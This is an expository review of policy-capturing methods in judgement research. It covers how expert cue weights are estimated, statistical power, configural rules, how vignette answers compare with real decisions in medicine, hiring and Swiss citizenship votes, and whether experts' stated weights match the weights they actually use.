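Raw weights have a different drawback in that they depend on the units. The invented doctor's weight for age is 0.32 points per year, which can't be compared directly with 20 points for an ECG. Standardising puts the cues on a common scale, but the weights then depend on which cases the researcher chose. If the patients in the cases were aged 30 and 85, the doctor would still add 0.32 points per year, but the standardised weight of age would rise from 0.19 to 0.39.

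When cues are correlated, there is no single correct way to divide the explained variance among them. If a doctor simply adds two blood markers that correlate at 0.9, either marker alone explains 95% of the variance in the ratings, but adding it to the other explains only another 5%. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that the doctor weights the markers equally. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw weight for this reason. It compared three patterns of correlation among cues, and the standardised weights, the cues' simple correlations with the ratings and their unique contributions all changed between patterns. Raw weights depend on the cues' units, but this is easy to solve by reporting the change in the rating over a stated range, such as 8 points between ages 45 and 70.

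Even a raw weight combines two things that a psychologist might want to separate. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, points out that a cue's effect depends on both its weight and its *scale value*, which is where the judge places each level of the cue on the scale of judgement. A doctor might add 8 points because age matters a good deal, or because age matters little but 70 seems very old. A researcher can estimate only the product of weight and scale value from the ratings. That product is enough to predict ratings, but it is harder to compare with the importance that doctors say they give to age.

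### Cues that go undetected

Researchers often count a cue as used only if its weight is statistically significant. With 32 ratings and four cues, a weight must be about 2.05 times its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level. The invented doctor's true weights are 7.9 times the standard error for pain, 5.3 times for ECG, 2.1 times for age and 0.5 times for smoking, so age barely passes and smoking falls far short.

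The estimates vary from one set of ratings to the next, so age won't always pass the test. The chance that the test will detect a cue, called its *power*, is about 53% for age and about 8% for smoking. Most researchers who studied this doctor would therefore report only two or three of the four cues the doctor uses. Raising the power to 80% would take about 60 ratings for age and about 900 for smoking.

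Beckstead argued that this mistake was common in studies of real experts, and he knew of no study in the field that reported the power of such tests. In one study, 26 psychiatrists decided whether to prescribe the drug haloperidol on the basis of eight symptoms. They appeared to use 2.4 symptoms on average at a significance level of 5%, 1.9 at 1% and 1.0 at 0.1%. In another, 40 doctors and four experts on treatment guidelines made 20 prescribing decisions each. The guideline experts had an average of 1.25 significant cues, but 20 decisions were only enough to detect the very strongest cues.

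The study of pig breeding has the same flaw. Each expert gave 128 ratings of pigs described on paper but only 16 of pigs in photographs. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the drop in the number of significant cues to the natural correlations between the pigs' features. Beckstead calculated the effect sizes and found that many cues were more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to the ratings of the descriptions.

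Consistent judges also appear to use more cues than erratic ones, so two people with the same rule could get different counts if one applied it less consistently. In a study with 160 cases and nineteen cues, Beckstead calculated how much variance the last cue would have to explain to be significant. The threshold was 0.8% if the other cues explained 90% of the variance in a judge's ratings, and 3.9% if they explained 50%.

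The obvious remedy is to have the expert rate more cases. Tom Stewart recommended at least 50 for four to ten uncorrelated cues, and Ray Cooksey thought 80 or 90 would be better. People can rate that many if the cases are short. In a study by Beckstead and a colleague, fifteen people rated 80 cases with eight cues each in 32 minutes on average.

Beckstead also suggested calculating the power of a test afterwards from the observed weight. In a textbook example with 30 cases and six cues, the test of one weight just missed significance and had a power of 42%. With ten more cases and the same estimate, the weight would have been significant. But this calculation uses the same numbers as the significance test, so it adds no information beyond the p-value. A confidence interval is more useful. If the estimate for smoking came out at exactly 1, the interval would run from a 6-point reduction in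 the rating to a 10-point increase, which is too wide to show that the doctor ignores smoking.

### One model per expert or one for all

Another way to get more ratings is to pool several experts' ratings and fit one model to them. A report from the Brunswik Society (2022) says that studies of naturally occurring judgements often do this, and cites pneumonia research that grouped the doctors of a region. Studies that fit a separate model to each person more often use cases on paper.

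Slovic's two brokers illustrate the risk of averaging different policies. The first had recruited the second as someone with a similar approach to choosing stocks, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32. A rising trend in yearly earnings increased the second broker's average rating by 2.11 points and the first's by 0.11. A pooled model would estimate the effect as 1.11 points, which is off by one point for each broker.

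Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, compared individual and pooled models on a larger scale. They asked 404 members of the public to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Small neural networks trained on one person's choices predicted that person's other choices better than a language model (GPT-2) trained on half of everybody's choices. The models differed in design as well as in whose choices they learned from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. Still, the pooled model did worse for both steady and unsteady participants.

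*Multilevel models*, also called mixed-effects models, are a compromise. They give each judge separate weights but assume that these weights vary around a group average, and they estimate both the average and the spread. Each judge's estimate then moves part of the way towards the group:

adjusted weight = λ × own estimate + (1 − λ) × group average, where λ = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true weights across judges. Suppose the invented doctor's colleagues have age weights that average 6, with a standard deviation of 2. If the doctor's own estimate is 4 with a standard error of 1.9, λ is 0.53 and the adjusted weight is 4.9. With four times as many ratings, λ rises to 0.82 and the adjusted weight is 4.4.

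The adjustment reduces error on average, and helps most when each expert has rated only a few cases. But it makes unusual experts look more ordinary than they are, and τ is hard to estimate from only two or three experts. If the goal is to describe one doctor who has rated a hundred cases, a separate regression is simpler and gives nearly the same answer.

### Whether experts add up the cues

Experts commonly say that they interpret one piece of information in the light of another, which psychologists call *configural* judgement. For example, many stock analysts say that a change in price means little until one knows how many shares were traded. Regression studies in the 1960s seemed to contradict such accounts. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) looked back on ten years of research and reported that a simple linear equation could predict the responses of many kinds of clinical judge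 at about the level of the judge's own reliability. Goldberg had already asked in a 1968 article whether the success of simple models meant that the mental processes were simple too.

Goldberg's result leaves room for configural judgement. If a judge's two ratings of the same cases correlate at 0.78, the average that Zhu found, 78% of the variance in the ratings is systematic. A linear model whose predictions also correlate at 0.78 with the ratings explains 0.78², or 61%, of the variance, so it misses 17% that is systematic. A model that captured the judge's rule perfectly would correlate at √0.78, or 0.88, with the ratings. The true gap may be smaller, because judges who remember their earlier answers make the systematic part look larger than it is.

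A good linear fit is also easy to get from someone who isn't adding at all. Imagine another invented doctor who looks at the ECG first. If it is abnormal, the rating is 80 and nothing else matters. If it is normal, the doctor rates pressing pain 50 and stabbing pain 20. The best-fitting weighted sum is

rating = 57.5 + 22.5 × ECG + 7.5 × pain

and it explains 91% of the variance. But it predicts that pressing pain always adds 15 points, when it really adds 30 with a normal ECG and none with an abnormal one. The high fit gives no hint of this. A pain × ECG column would reveal it, with a weight of −7.5, which is about four times its standard error in a design with 32 ratings and the same random error as before.

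Linear models do well here because both cues only ever push the rating upwards. Ganzach's *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (1998) explains that Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had argued in 1974 that when each cue works in one direction regardless of the others, a non-linear rule explains little that a linear model doesn't. This is a good reason to use linear models for prediction, but it also makes their success weak evidence about how experts think, as Hoffman had already warned with his paramorphic models.

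Studies that looked for configural judgement have usually found some. Hoffman, Slovic and Leonard Rorer had radiologists judge from X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant. Many interpreted some signs in combination, but a linear model still predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. For Slovic's two brokers, factors taken separately explained 72% and 80% of the variance, and interactions explained only 7% and 5%. But when Slovic added up the sizes of the effects instead of their squares, interactions made up 27% and 19% of the total. He concluded that psychologists had underestimated configural thinking because of the variance percentages.

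The higher percentages are probably overestimates. Eleven factors form 55 pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce almost three significant interactions by chance. Slovic found five in each broker's ratings. Estimates of small effects that pass such a test also tend to be too high. But two of the interactions appeared in both brokers' ratings in almost exactly the same form, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In one of them, high trading volume was a good sign when a share's support trend was rising and a bad sign when it was falling. The first broker explained that a fall on high volume means everyone is selling, whereas a fall on low volume means that holders are confident enough to keep their shares. He said this after Slovic had shown him a graph of the effect, so he may have come up with the explanation only then.

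Researchers can also miss configural rules by testing the wrong ones. Goldberg's own evidence came largely from Paul Meehl's data, in which 29 clinicians had rated 861 personality profiles for psychosis. In a reanalysis, *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, Ganzach blamed earlier failures on a lack of good non-linear models and got a better fit than the linear model by adding the *scatter* of the scores. Suppose one patient scores 70 and 70 on two scales related to psychosis, and another scores 90 and 50. Their averages are equal, but the clinicians tended to see the second patient as more psychotic, as if they gave extra weight to the highest score. This is a sensible rule if one strong symptom is enough for a diagnosis. However, scatter adds little to prediction. In the 1998 study, including it raised the correlation with the patients' actual diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of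 data and from 0.41 to 0.45 in the other.

Some psychologists propose that people use rules much simpler than a weighted sum. Mandeep Dhami and Clare Harries fitted regressions and "matching heuristics" to 100 decisions by medical practitioners. In a matching heuristic, the judge checks cues one at a time and decides as soon as one has a critical value. The regressions contained 3.13 cues on average and the heuristics 1.22. Beckstead objected that the regression count would have been lower at a stricter significance level. The number of cues in a model is therefore poor evidence of whether people use a weighted sum or a simpler rule.

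Interviews can suggest which rules to test. People interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) described how they would allocate kidneys. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and others counted the features that favoured each patient and chose the patient with more. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built a model that could represent such rules. It learns a curve or threshold for each feature and adds up the results. In some versions, the curve or threshold for one feature can depend on another feature.

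Cousins and colleagues first tested the model on five simulated people whose rules they had written. It predicted 89% of the choices in held-out cases, compared with 85% for a linear model (a logistic regression, the usual version for yes-or-no choices), and it recovered thresholds that the linear model missed. The advantage nearly disappeared with real people. Both models predicted 90% of choices in a study of 15 people, and in a study of 40 the new model predicted 90% and the linear model 89%. In the new model of one participant's choices, having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. The linear model showed neither pattern but was right almost as often, 76% of the time against 78%. The simulations show that the method can find such rules where they exist, but the evidence that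 this participant followed them is much weaker because the two models were almost equally accurate.

### The same case on another day

The accuracy of any model of a judge is limited by how often the judge would answer the same case differently. Keswani and colleagues measured this by giving participants three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of kidney patients described by eight features, including years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

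On average, people gave their less frequent answer to a pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 34% to 38%, rather than 50%, because each pair came up only six to ten times. People were more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were more evenly split.

Instability was also greater among people who used many features and modestly greater among those who took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues took these patterns as evidence that the changes were not just random noise. The link between instability and difficulty doesn't support that conclusion, because a constant amount of noise would also reverse close decisions more often than easy ones.

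A better sign of real change is that the fitted models changed over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Sixty choices are few for estimating eight weights, so the models would have differed somewhat even if nobody had changed their mind. But agreement between them fell as the time between sessions grew (a weak correlation of −0.12), which estimation error alone wouldn't explain.

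The drift affected prediction mainly for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable. The individual models' error rates were 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures. For the unstable group, a model trained on one session also usually became less accurate as the person made more choices. The participants were members of the public who had probably never faced such decisions, so doctors who allocate kidneys might be more stable.

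The steadier participants tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have tired and started taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to discard the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but the choices look the same either way. Some people may have had no settled preference at first, which a forced choice between two patients would hide. Letting people answer "undecided", and asking them why when they change an answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

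## Checking answers on hypothetical cases against real decisions

A doctor who gives the same vignette the same rating every time may still decide differently with a real patient. A wrong rating on paper harms nobody, and the vignette supplies every fact without the doctor having to ask. Applying a captured policy to real patients therefore requires evidence that doctors judge described cases much as they judge real ones.

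### What has to match

Real and hypothetical decisions can agree on how often a decision is made, which cues influence it most, and how large each cue's effect is. Agreement on one doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. In an invented example, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient immediately, and half of the patients have an abnormal ECG. The table shows the share of patients the doctor treats immediately in real decisions and in two possible sets of vignette results.

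| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG | Overall rate | Effect of the ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20 points |
| Vignettes, result A | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40 points |
| Vignettes, result B | 55% | 75% | 65% | 20 points |

Under result A, the overall treatment rate is right but the ECG has twice its real effect. If pressing pain adds 30 points in every setting, the ranking is wrong too, because the ECG matters less than pain with real patients but more than pain in the hypothetical cases. Under result B, the ECG's effect is right but the overall treatment rate is too high. Result B would still be useful to a researcher who only wants to know which facts matter most, but it would mislead a developer who wants to predict how many patients the doctor will treat.

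Economists use the term *hypothetical bias* for the difference between choices with and without real consequences. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which people overstated what they would pay for public goods, such as environmental services, by 35% to 200%. But most tests of hypothetical bias compare only average answers, and Fitzgerald shows that bias in the average has no general relationship with bias in a treatment effect. In three experiments that varied both the stakes and a treatment, the two biases sometimes had opposite signs. Cue weights are effects too, so equal averages are poor evidence that they carry over to real decisions.

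### Similar effects but a different rate

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let citizens vote on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, then cast a secret ballot. The leaflets make these votes an unusually good benchmark, because researchers can see what voters knew about each applicant. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2011) found that country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic, including language skills and economic credentials.

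More than ten years after the last of these votes, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. Each person judged invented applicants in ten tasks, and the applicants varied in the characteristics the leaflets had listed. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five survey designs and analysed the answers of those aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the real referendums. They later gave one of the designs to students and staff at a Zurich university.

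| Survey design | Average gap from the real effects | Largest gap | People who accepted every applicant | Correlation of predictions with real votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% | 0.44 |
| Two applicants in text | 3 points | 15 points | 63% | 0.29 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% | 0.29 |
| One applicant in text | 4 points | 17 points | 72% | 0.26 |
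| Two in a table, choose one | 4 points | 21 points | Not possible | 0.34 |
| Two in a table, choose one (students and staff) | 7 points | 28 points | Not possible | 0.13 |

In the real votes, voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar Dutch applicants. The survey that showed two applicants side by side in a table, and let people accept or reject each one, reproduced this gap almost exactly. The survey that described one applicant in a paragraph looked most like the leaflets, but it found no statistically significant effect for any country of origin.

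The average gap is a lenient measure because most of the 21 effects were small in the real votes. The single-paragraph design came within 4 points on average even though it missed the main finding. Correlation is a stricter measure. A model fitted to the real votes themselves reached a correlation of 0.58, so the best survey design achieved about three-quarters of what was possible.

Even that design underestimated the overall rejection rate, predicting that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants when they rejected 37%. A model trained on these survey answers would identify fairly well which applicants were most at risk of rejection, but would predict far too few rejections.

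The university sample did much worse. It showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants and a 10-point penalty for Germans, which suggests the choice of judges can matter more than the format. All these figures are averages over many people, and the ballots were secret, so the study can't show whether any one voter used the same weights in the hypothetical cases as in the real vote.

*Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (November 2025) took five field studies of nudges, which are small changes meant to steer people's behaviour, and approximated each with four styles of hypothetical scenario. The resulting 20 experiments had 16,114 participants in total. Here too, effects carried over better in direction than in size. The scenarios nearly always gave the right direction, but their estimates of size varied widely. Getting only the direction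 right would add little in policy capturing, since most doctors already know that an abnormal ECG makes a case more urgent.

### A similar rate but different effects

Studies of hiring have produced almost the reverse of the Swiss result. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers who had advertised apprenticeships. They randomly gave each applicant a German or a Turkish name, and either a school-leaving certificate alone or the certificate plus unfinished higher education. Eight weeks later, they invited the same employers to judge eight similar applicants in a survey, which 480 completed. They told the employers that these applicants were fictitious, but not that they had already received a fictitious application.

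Employers invited 54% of the applicants in the field and 59% in the survey. The survey also included less qualified applicants, so its rate for comparable ones was somewhat higher. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in the field and by 0.1 points in the survey. Having dropped out of higher education raised it by a statistically insignificant 2.8 points in the field and lowered it by 5 points in the survey. A researcher relying on the survey would conclude that employers cared about dropping out and ignored ethnicity, but the field results suggest that ethnicity mattered more.

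Pickett (2025) argued that the comparison was invalid because the two experiments differed in too many ways. They used different names, photographs and levels for some cues, different stories about the applicants, and different degrees of anonymity for employers. Forster and Neugebauer (2025), in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, replied that matching the levels exactly would not solve the problem, because the other applicants for a job would still differ. They also doubted that a survey can ever reproduce real-life cue levels exactly.

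Pickett's objection is strong if the question is whether hypothetical stakes alone change people's judgement, because any of these differences could have produced the gap. It matters less to someone who wants to know whether a carefully made survey predicts hiring, since every practical survey will differ from real applications in some of these ways. The data can also be interpreted differently. FORRT's *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2025 reanalysis by Schimke and colleagues that emphasises how effects vary between groups.

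Two earlier studies had results similar to the German one. In 2005, Pager and Quillian found that employers who said in a telephone survey that they were open to hiring ex-offenders did not act accordingly when such people applied. In 2020, Wulff and Villadsen found ethnic discrimination in a field experiment but not in a survey.

Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, reviewed 16 validation studies and proposed an explanation for the mixed results. Where social norms are weak or the decision-maker has little at stake, vignettes often identify the right causes but overstate how often people act. Where norms are strong and the stakes are high, as in hiring, vignettes get both the rates and the causes wrong. This explanation fits the Swiss votes, in which discrimination was sensitive but voters had almost nothing at stake personally. It fits the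 German result on dropouts less well, because an employer who considers an applicant's education breaks no norm.

### Doctors do less in the clinic than on paper, but not always

The most direct test with practising experts uses *standardised patients*, actors who visit a doctor unannounced with a rehearsed illness and then record what the doctor did. John Peabody and colleagues sent actors to American clinics and gave the doctors there vignettes of the same cases. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), 20 doctors handled eight cases each. They carried out 76.2% of the recommended steps with the actors and 71.0% in the vignettes. The medical records of the actors' visits showed 65.6%.

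A larger study found nearly the same gaps. *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* reports that 144 of 163 eligible doctors agreed to take part and the researchers randomly selected 116 of them. The doctors scored 73% with actors, 68% with vignettes and 63% from records, according to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004). They knew that actors might visit during the year, which may have made them more careful with all their patients.

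These studies are good evidence that vignettes can measure the average quality of care a group of doctors provides. They provide little evidence about policy capturing, because a score for completed steps doesn't show how much weight a doctor gives each cue. Two doctors could each complete 70% of the steps and disagree completely about which patients are urgent.

Similar comparisons in China and India found a much larger gap in the opposite direction. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* found that village and township doctors managed 81% of tuberculosis cases correctly in vignettes, 45 percentage points more than when actors presented the same illness. In a similar study in Delhi, *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, doctors were 62 percentage points more likely to order a chest X-ray or a sputum test in vignettes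 than with actors. Doctors in both places also gave the actors more unnecessary medicines than they prescribed in the vignettes. Researchers call the difference between vignettes and practice the *know-do gap*, since the doctors evidently knew what to do.

*Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness* (Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2013 to 2015 to link the vignette answers of 852 health workers in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria to observations of 2,212 ordinary visits by sick children. The gap between vignette answers and practice varied with the decision. For malaria, 87% of health workers recommended the right type of drug in the vignettes, and 76% of children with that diagnosis received it. For dehydration, 77% recommended fluids, and 51% of children received them.

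For pneumonia the figures are 75% and 74%, but they aren't directly comparable because the Nigerian health workers had no pneumonia vignette, so only the second figure includes Nigeria. In the Congo, 72% of health workers recommended an antibiotic in the vignette and 81% of the children received one. In Burundi the figures were 81% and 95%, though the second rests on only 20 children. Health workers in both countries thus gave antibiotics more often than their answers implied, as the Chinese doctors did. A single correction that assumed people do less than they say would have made the predictions for pneumonia worse.

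*Surveys in clinical research* notes that most evidence for the validity of clinical vignettes comes from low-risk conditions. That evidence doesn't show whether doctors' ratings of hypothetical chest pain cases match their real decisions, because chest pain can mean a heart attack, which is high-risk.

### Whether individuals do what they said

Most of these comparisons concern groups, whereas policy capturing usually concerns one person. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) compared the hypothetical and real choices of 769 Hungarians. In 2022, each person rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to donate their social media data to each of twelve hypothetical research projects. About nine months later, they received a real invitation to donate their data.

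The correlation between stated willingness to donate and actual donation was 0.28. Of the people who gave the highest rating, 35% donated, compared with 8% of those who gave the lowest. Donating meant downloading files from Facebook and Google and uploading them again, and 24% of the sample gave up during that step. Some people who had answered sincerely may have found the process too difficult.

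Personality and education also predicted the two outcomes differently. People who scored high on openness were more willing in the vignettes but no more likely to donate. University graduates were no more willing, but their predicted chance of donating was over 30%, compared with less than 10% for the least educated. These results concern characteristics of the respondents. The study doesn't show whether a vignette cue such as payment had the same effect on real donations, because everyone received much the same invitation.

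### Why the answers differ and what helps

One likely cause is that nothing depends on the answer, so people take less care. Experimental economists deal with this by making choices count, either always or with some known probability. Someone studying an admissions committee could mix real applications with invented ones and tell the members that some of their ratings will be used. Fitzgerald cites a review of 31 studies in which real stakes almost always brought choices closer to what theory predicted. But researchers measured this in different ways, usually without standard errors. Less noise also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of the cues' effects.

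No researcher can attach real consequences to an invented patient, so making the task more engaging may be the only option. In the Swiss survey, the share of people who accepted every applicant fell from 72% to 56% when the researchers replaced one applicant in text with two in a table. If a share *s* of people pay no attention to the profiles, then

measured effect = (1 − s) × effect among attentive people

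If everyone who accepted all the applicants was inattentive, the first design would show only 28% of the effect among attentive people, and the second 44%. These figures overstate the problem if some who accepted everyone did so sincerely. Random assignment still makes it clear that the format changed people's answers, and the pairs came closer to the real votes. Forcing people to choose one applicant from each pair is worse, because it fixes the overall acceptance rate at half. In the Swiss survey, it also greatly overstated the advantage of having been born in Switzerland.

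People may also give answers that make them look good. In a 2008 poll reported in Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013), 88% of Swiss voters said that naturalisation decisions should not discriminate by country of origin. The paired survey still recovered the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. People can judge an applicant with seven characteristics without committing to a view on discrimination, which is a good reason to use vignettes instead of direct questions for sensitive cues.

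That protection failed in the German hiring study. Forster and Neugebauer tried to correct the problem afterwards by looking only at employers who scored low on a scale of socially desirable responding, but this group showed no ethnic penalty either. Dropping employers who answered quickly or thought little of surveys didn't help. The desirability scale had only six questions and modest reliability, so it may have failed to identify the candid employers. Greater anonymity might work better, but Forster and Neugebauer didn't test it.

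Repeated vignettes can also draw attention to the cue the researcher is studying. An employer who sees eight applicants in a row may notice that some have Turkish names and guess the study's purpose, or compare educational histories more closely than usual. Varying other details can make the cue less conspicuous. Forster and Neugebauer varied school grades and other details to make the applicants more realistic and less repetitive, which may also have drawn attention away from the names. They also reran the analysis with only the first vignette each employer saw, before any pattern could emerge, and the answers matched real decisions no better.

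That check was too weak to rule the explanation out. With 480 first answers, half of them about Turkish applicants, the standard error of the name's effect is about 4.5 points, so the check would often miss a real 7-point penalty. The remedy can also conflict with the need to keep respondents engaged. Showing two applicants side by side makes every difference between them obvious, but this format worked best in Switzerland.

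Missing context is a particular problem for experts because they know what else they would normally find out. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), researchers showed judges how changing one fact about a defendant would alter an algorithm's recommendation on pretrial release. The judges took the change as real and revised their own decisions, and one wanted to know what the added pending charge was. Once the researchers explained that the change was hypothetical, the judges rightly ignored it, since it was only meant to explain the algorithm. But their first reaction suggests presenting an altered case as a complete new case, with the details of the charge included.

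Evidence is mixed on whether hypothetical answers match real decisions better when the descriptions are richer or closer to the real case. Kmetty and Stefkovics found that willingness in the vignettes closest to the real request explained 11% of the variation in how far people got with the real donation, compared with 8% for all twelve vignettes. Forster and Neugebauer gave employers a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and still found different effects in hypothetical and real decisions. Limiting the analysis to the 61% of recruiters who thought the applicants resembled real ones made no difference. The Swiss survey had an advantage few others can have, because the real voters also decided from a short written description.

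The last cause is that people making real decisions have to look for information that a vignette gives them. In the vignettes, the invented doctor is told the ECG result, and an abnormal result adds 20 points to the urgency rating while the older age adds 8. Suppose that in practice the doctor orders an ECG for only a third of patients before deciding, and treats the rest as if the result were normal. An abnormal heart then adds an average of 20/3, or about 7 points, so age becomes the more influential cue even though the doctor's rule hasn't changed.

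Health workers overlook some cues more than others. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* compared what Ethiopian health workers knew to check with what they checked. In the knowledge test, 84% mentioned checking for diarrhoea, but only 41% asked about it in practice. For blood in the stool, 32% mentioned it in the test and 43% asked about it in practice, a difference that could be due to chance.

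Researchers can make a vignette more like a consultation by withholding facts until the doctor asks for them. In *Assessing competence of mid-level providers delivering primary health care in India*, an interviewer played a patient, described the main complaint, and gave a standard answer to each relevant question. The Burundian vignettes used by Clarke-Deelder and colleagues also withheld information. In Burundi, 94% of health workers recommended the right malaria drug in the vignette, and 96% of children received it in practice. In Nigeria, where interviewers asked open-ended questions instead, 86% of health workers recommended the right drug and 52% of children received it. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the closer match in Burundi can't be attributed to the vignette format.

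There is also direct evidence that withholding information isn't enough to make vignette answers match practice. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes vignettes in which a member of the survey team played the patient, and the gap between doctors' answers and their actual practice remained very large in both China and India. The doctors knew they were being tested and probably tried harder. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* concludes that vignettes measure what health workers know much better than what they do. A captured policy may therefore accurately describe how a doctor judges when fully informed and paying attention, but poorly predict what the same doctor will decide on a busy night.

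### A check on a small sample of real decisions

A researcher can test for these problems with a modest number of real cases. The procedure below uses 60 decisions by the invented doctor about whether to treat a patient immediately.

1. Decide beforehand whether the overall rate, the ranking or the effect sizes need to match, and how large a gap would matter.
2. Record the real decisions first, along with what the doctor knew at that moment. An observer should do this where possible, because records leave things out. In another study by Peabody's team, they correctly noted secondary diagnoses in only 27% of cases.
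3. Some weeks later, rewrite the same cases as vignettes, remove identifying details, and mix them with others. Starting with the vignettes could reveal the purpose of the study. Memory may be a smaller problem, since the doctors' vignette answers in the 2000 study didn't seem to depend on whether they had seen an actor with the same case.
4. Repeat some vignettes. If the doctor reverses one answer in ten on paper, some of the disagreement between paper and practice is ordinary inconsistency.
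5. Compare the rates case by case. If the doctor would treat nine patients only on paper and treated three only in reality, the rate on paper is 10 points too high, with a standard error of 5.6 points. Two unrelated samples of 60 would give a standard error of about 9.
6. Use the model fitted to the original vignettes to predict the chance of treatment for each real patient. Subtract this from 1 if the doctor treated the patient at once and from 0 if not, and then regress the differences on the cues, coded so that each averages zero. The intercept estimates the error in the overall rate, and each weight estimates the error in that cue's effect.

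Sixty decisions will reveal only large errors in the cues' effects. Even if half the patients have an abnormal ECG and the cues are uncorrelated, the standard error for the ECG's effect is about 13 percentage points, and halving it takes 240 decisions. If only the overall rate is off, the researcher can shift the model's intercept and test it again on new patients. Shifting the intercept won't correct a cue's effect, so if one is clearly wrong, the researcher needs to refit that cue's weight using real decisions.

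## Comparing the weights experts state with the weights they use

Asking experts for their weights is much quicker than estimating them from dozens of ratings. Researchers have often compared the stated weights with the estimated ones, and most concluded that experts have only limited self-insight, though some more recent experiments have found a good deal of it. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask for the weights and how they score the answers.

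### Dividing 100 points

In 1960, Hoffman proposed a method that became widespread. The judge divides 100 points among the cues by how much each mattered, and the researcher rescales the revealed weights to add to 100 as well. Suppose the invented doctor, after rating the vignettes, gives 30 points each to pain and the ECG and 20 each to age and smoking.

| Cue | Stated weight | Revealed weight | Difference |
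|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| ECG | 30 | 33 | −3 |
| Age | 20 | 13 | +7 |
| Smoking | 20 | 3 | +17 |

The doctor correctly ranks pain and the ECG above the other two cues, but gives pain far too few points and smoking about six times its revealed weight. To make the stated weights match the revealed ones, the doctor would have to move about 23 of the 100 points.

Yet the correlation between the two sets of weights is high, at 0.92, because it depends on the pattern of the points and not on how far apart they are. It would still be 0.92 if the doctor had answered 26, 26, 24 and 24.

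Researchers also test stated weights by using them to predict the judge's ratings. A sum weighted by this doctor's stated points explains 61% of the variance, compared with 75% for the doctor's actual rule and 49% for a sum that gives every cue the same weight. Stated weights can therefore predict a judge's ratings fairly well even when the judge misplaces almost a quarter of the points.

The result also depends on how the researcher measures revealed weights. Comparing the stated points with each cue's share of the explained variance (66, 29, 5 and 0.3) raises the number of misplaced points from 23 to 36, even though the doctor's judgements are the same. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, notes that most measures of a cue's importance amount to its contribution to the variance. Some of the overstatement of minor cues in older studies may come from squaring the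 weights.

Judges who weight their cues fairly evenly can seem to have little insight even when they have a lot. Suppose another invented doctor has true weights of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and correctly divides the points 30, 27, 23 and 20. With 32 ratings and the same random error as before, the estimated weights will often be in the wrong order, and their correlation with the stated weights will average only about 0.55. For the original doctor, whose true weights differ much more, the correlation would average about 0.97 if the stated weights were perfectly accurate.

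It is therefore better to check each stated weight against the confidence interval for that cue. The original doctor's most alarming case scores 60 points more than the least alarming one, so a stated weight of 20 out of 100 for smoking implies that smoking adds 12 points (20% of 60) to the rating. In the earlier example, the interval for smoking stopped at a 10-point increase, which casts doubt on the stated weight.

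### Overstated minor cues

In *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*, a review of a field that had already produced several hundred studies, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) noted that people tend to overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate the few that dominate. The invented doctor's answers follow this pattern. Judges spread their points too evenly across the cues and hardly ever give a cue zero.

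In a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, 131 students assessed 175 nations described by four cues. Almost all the students (98%) reported using all four, but according to the fitted models only 26% did. Beckstead pointed out that weak cues can escape detection, but that is less of a problem with so many cases. If the cues were uncorrelated and the researchers used the usual 5% test, a cue with a standardised weight much above 0.1 would probably have been significant.

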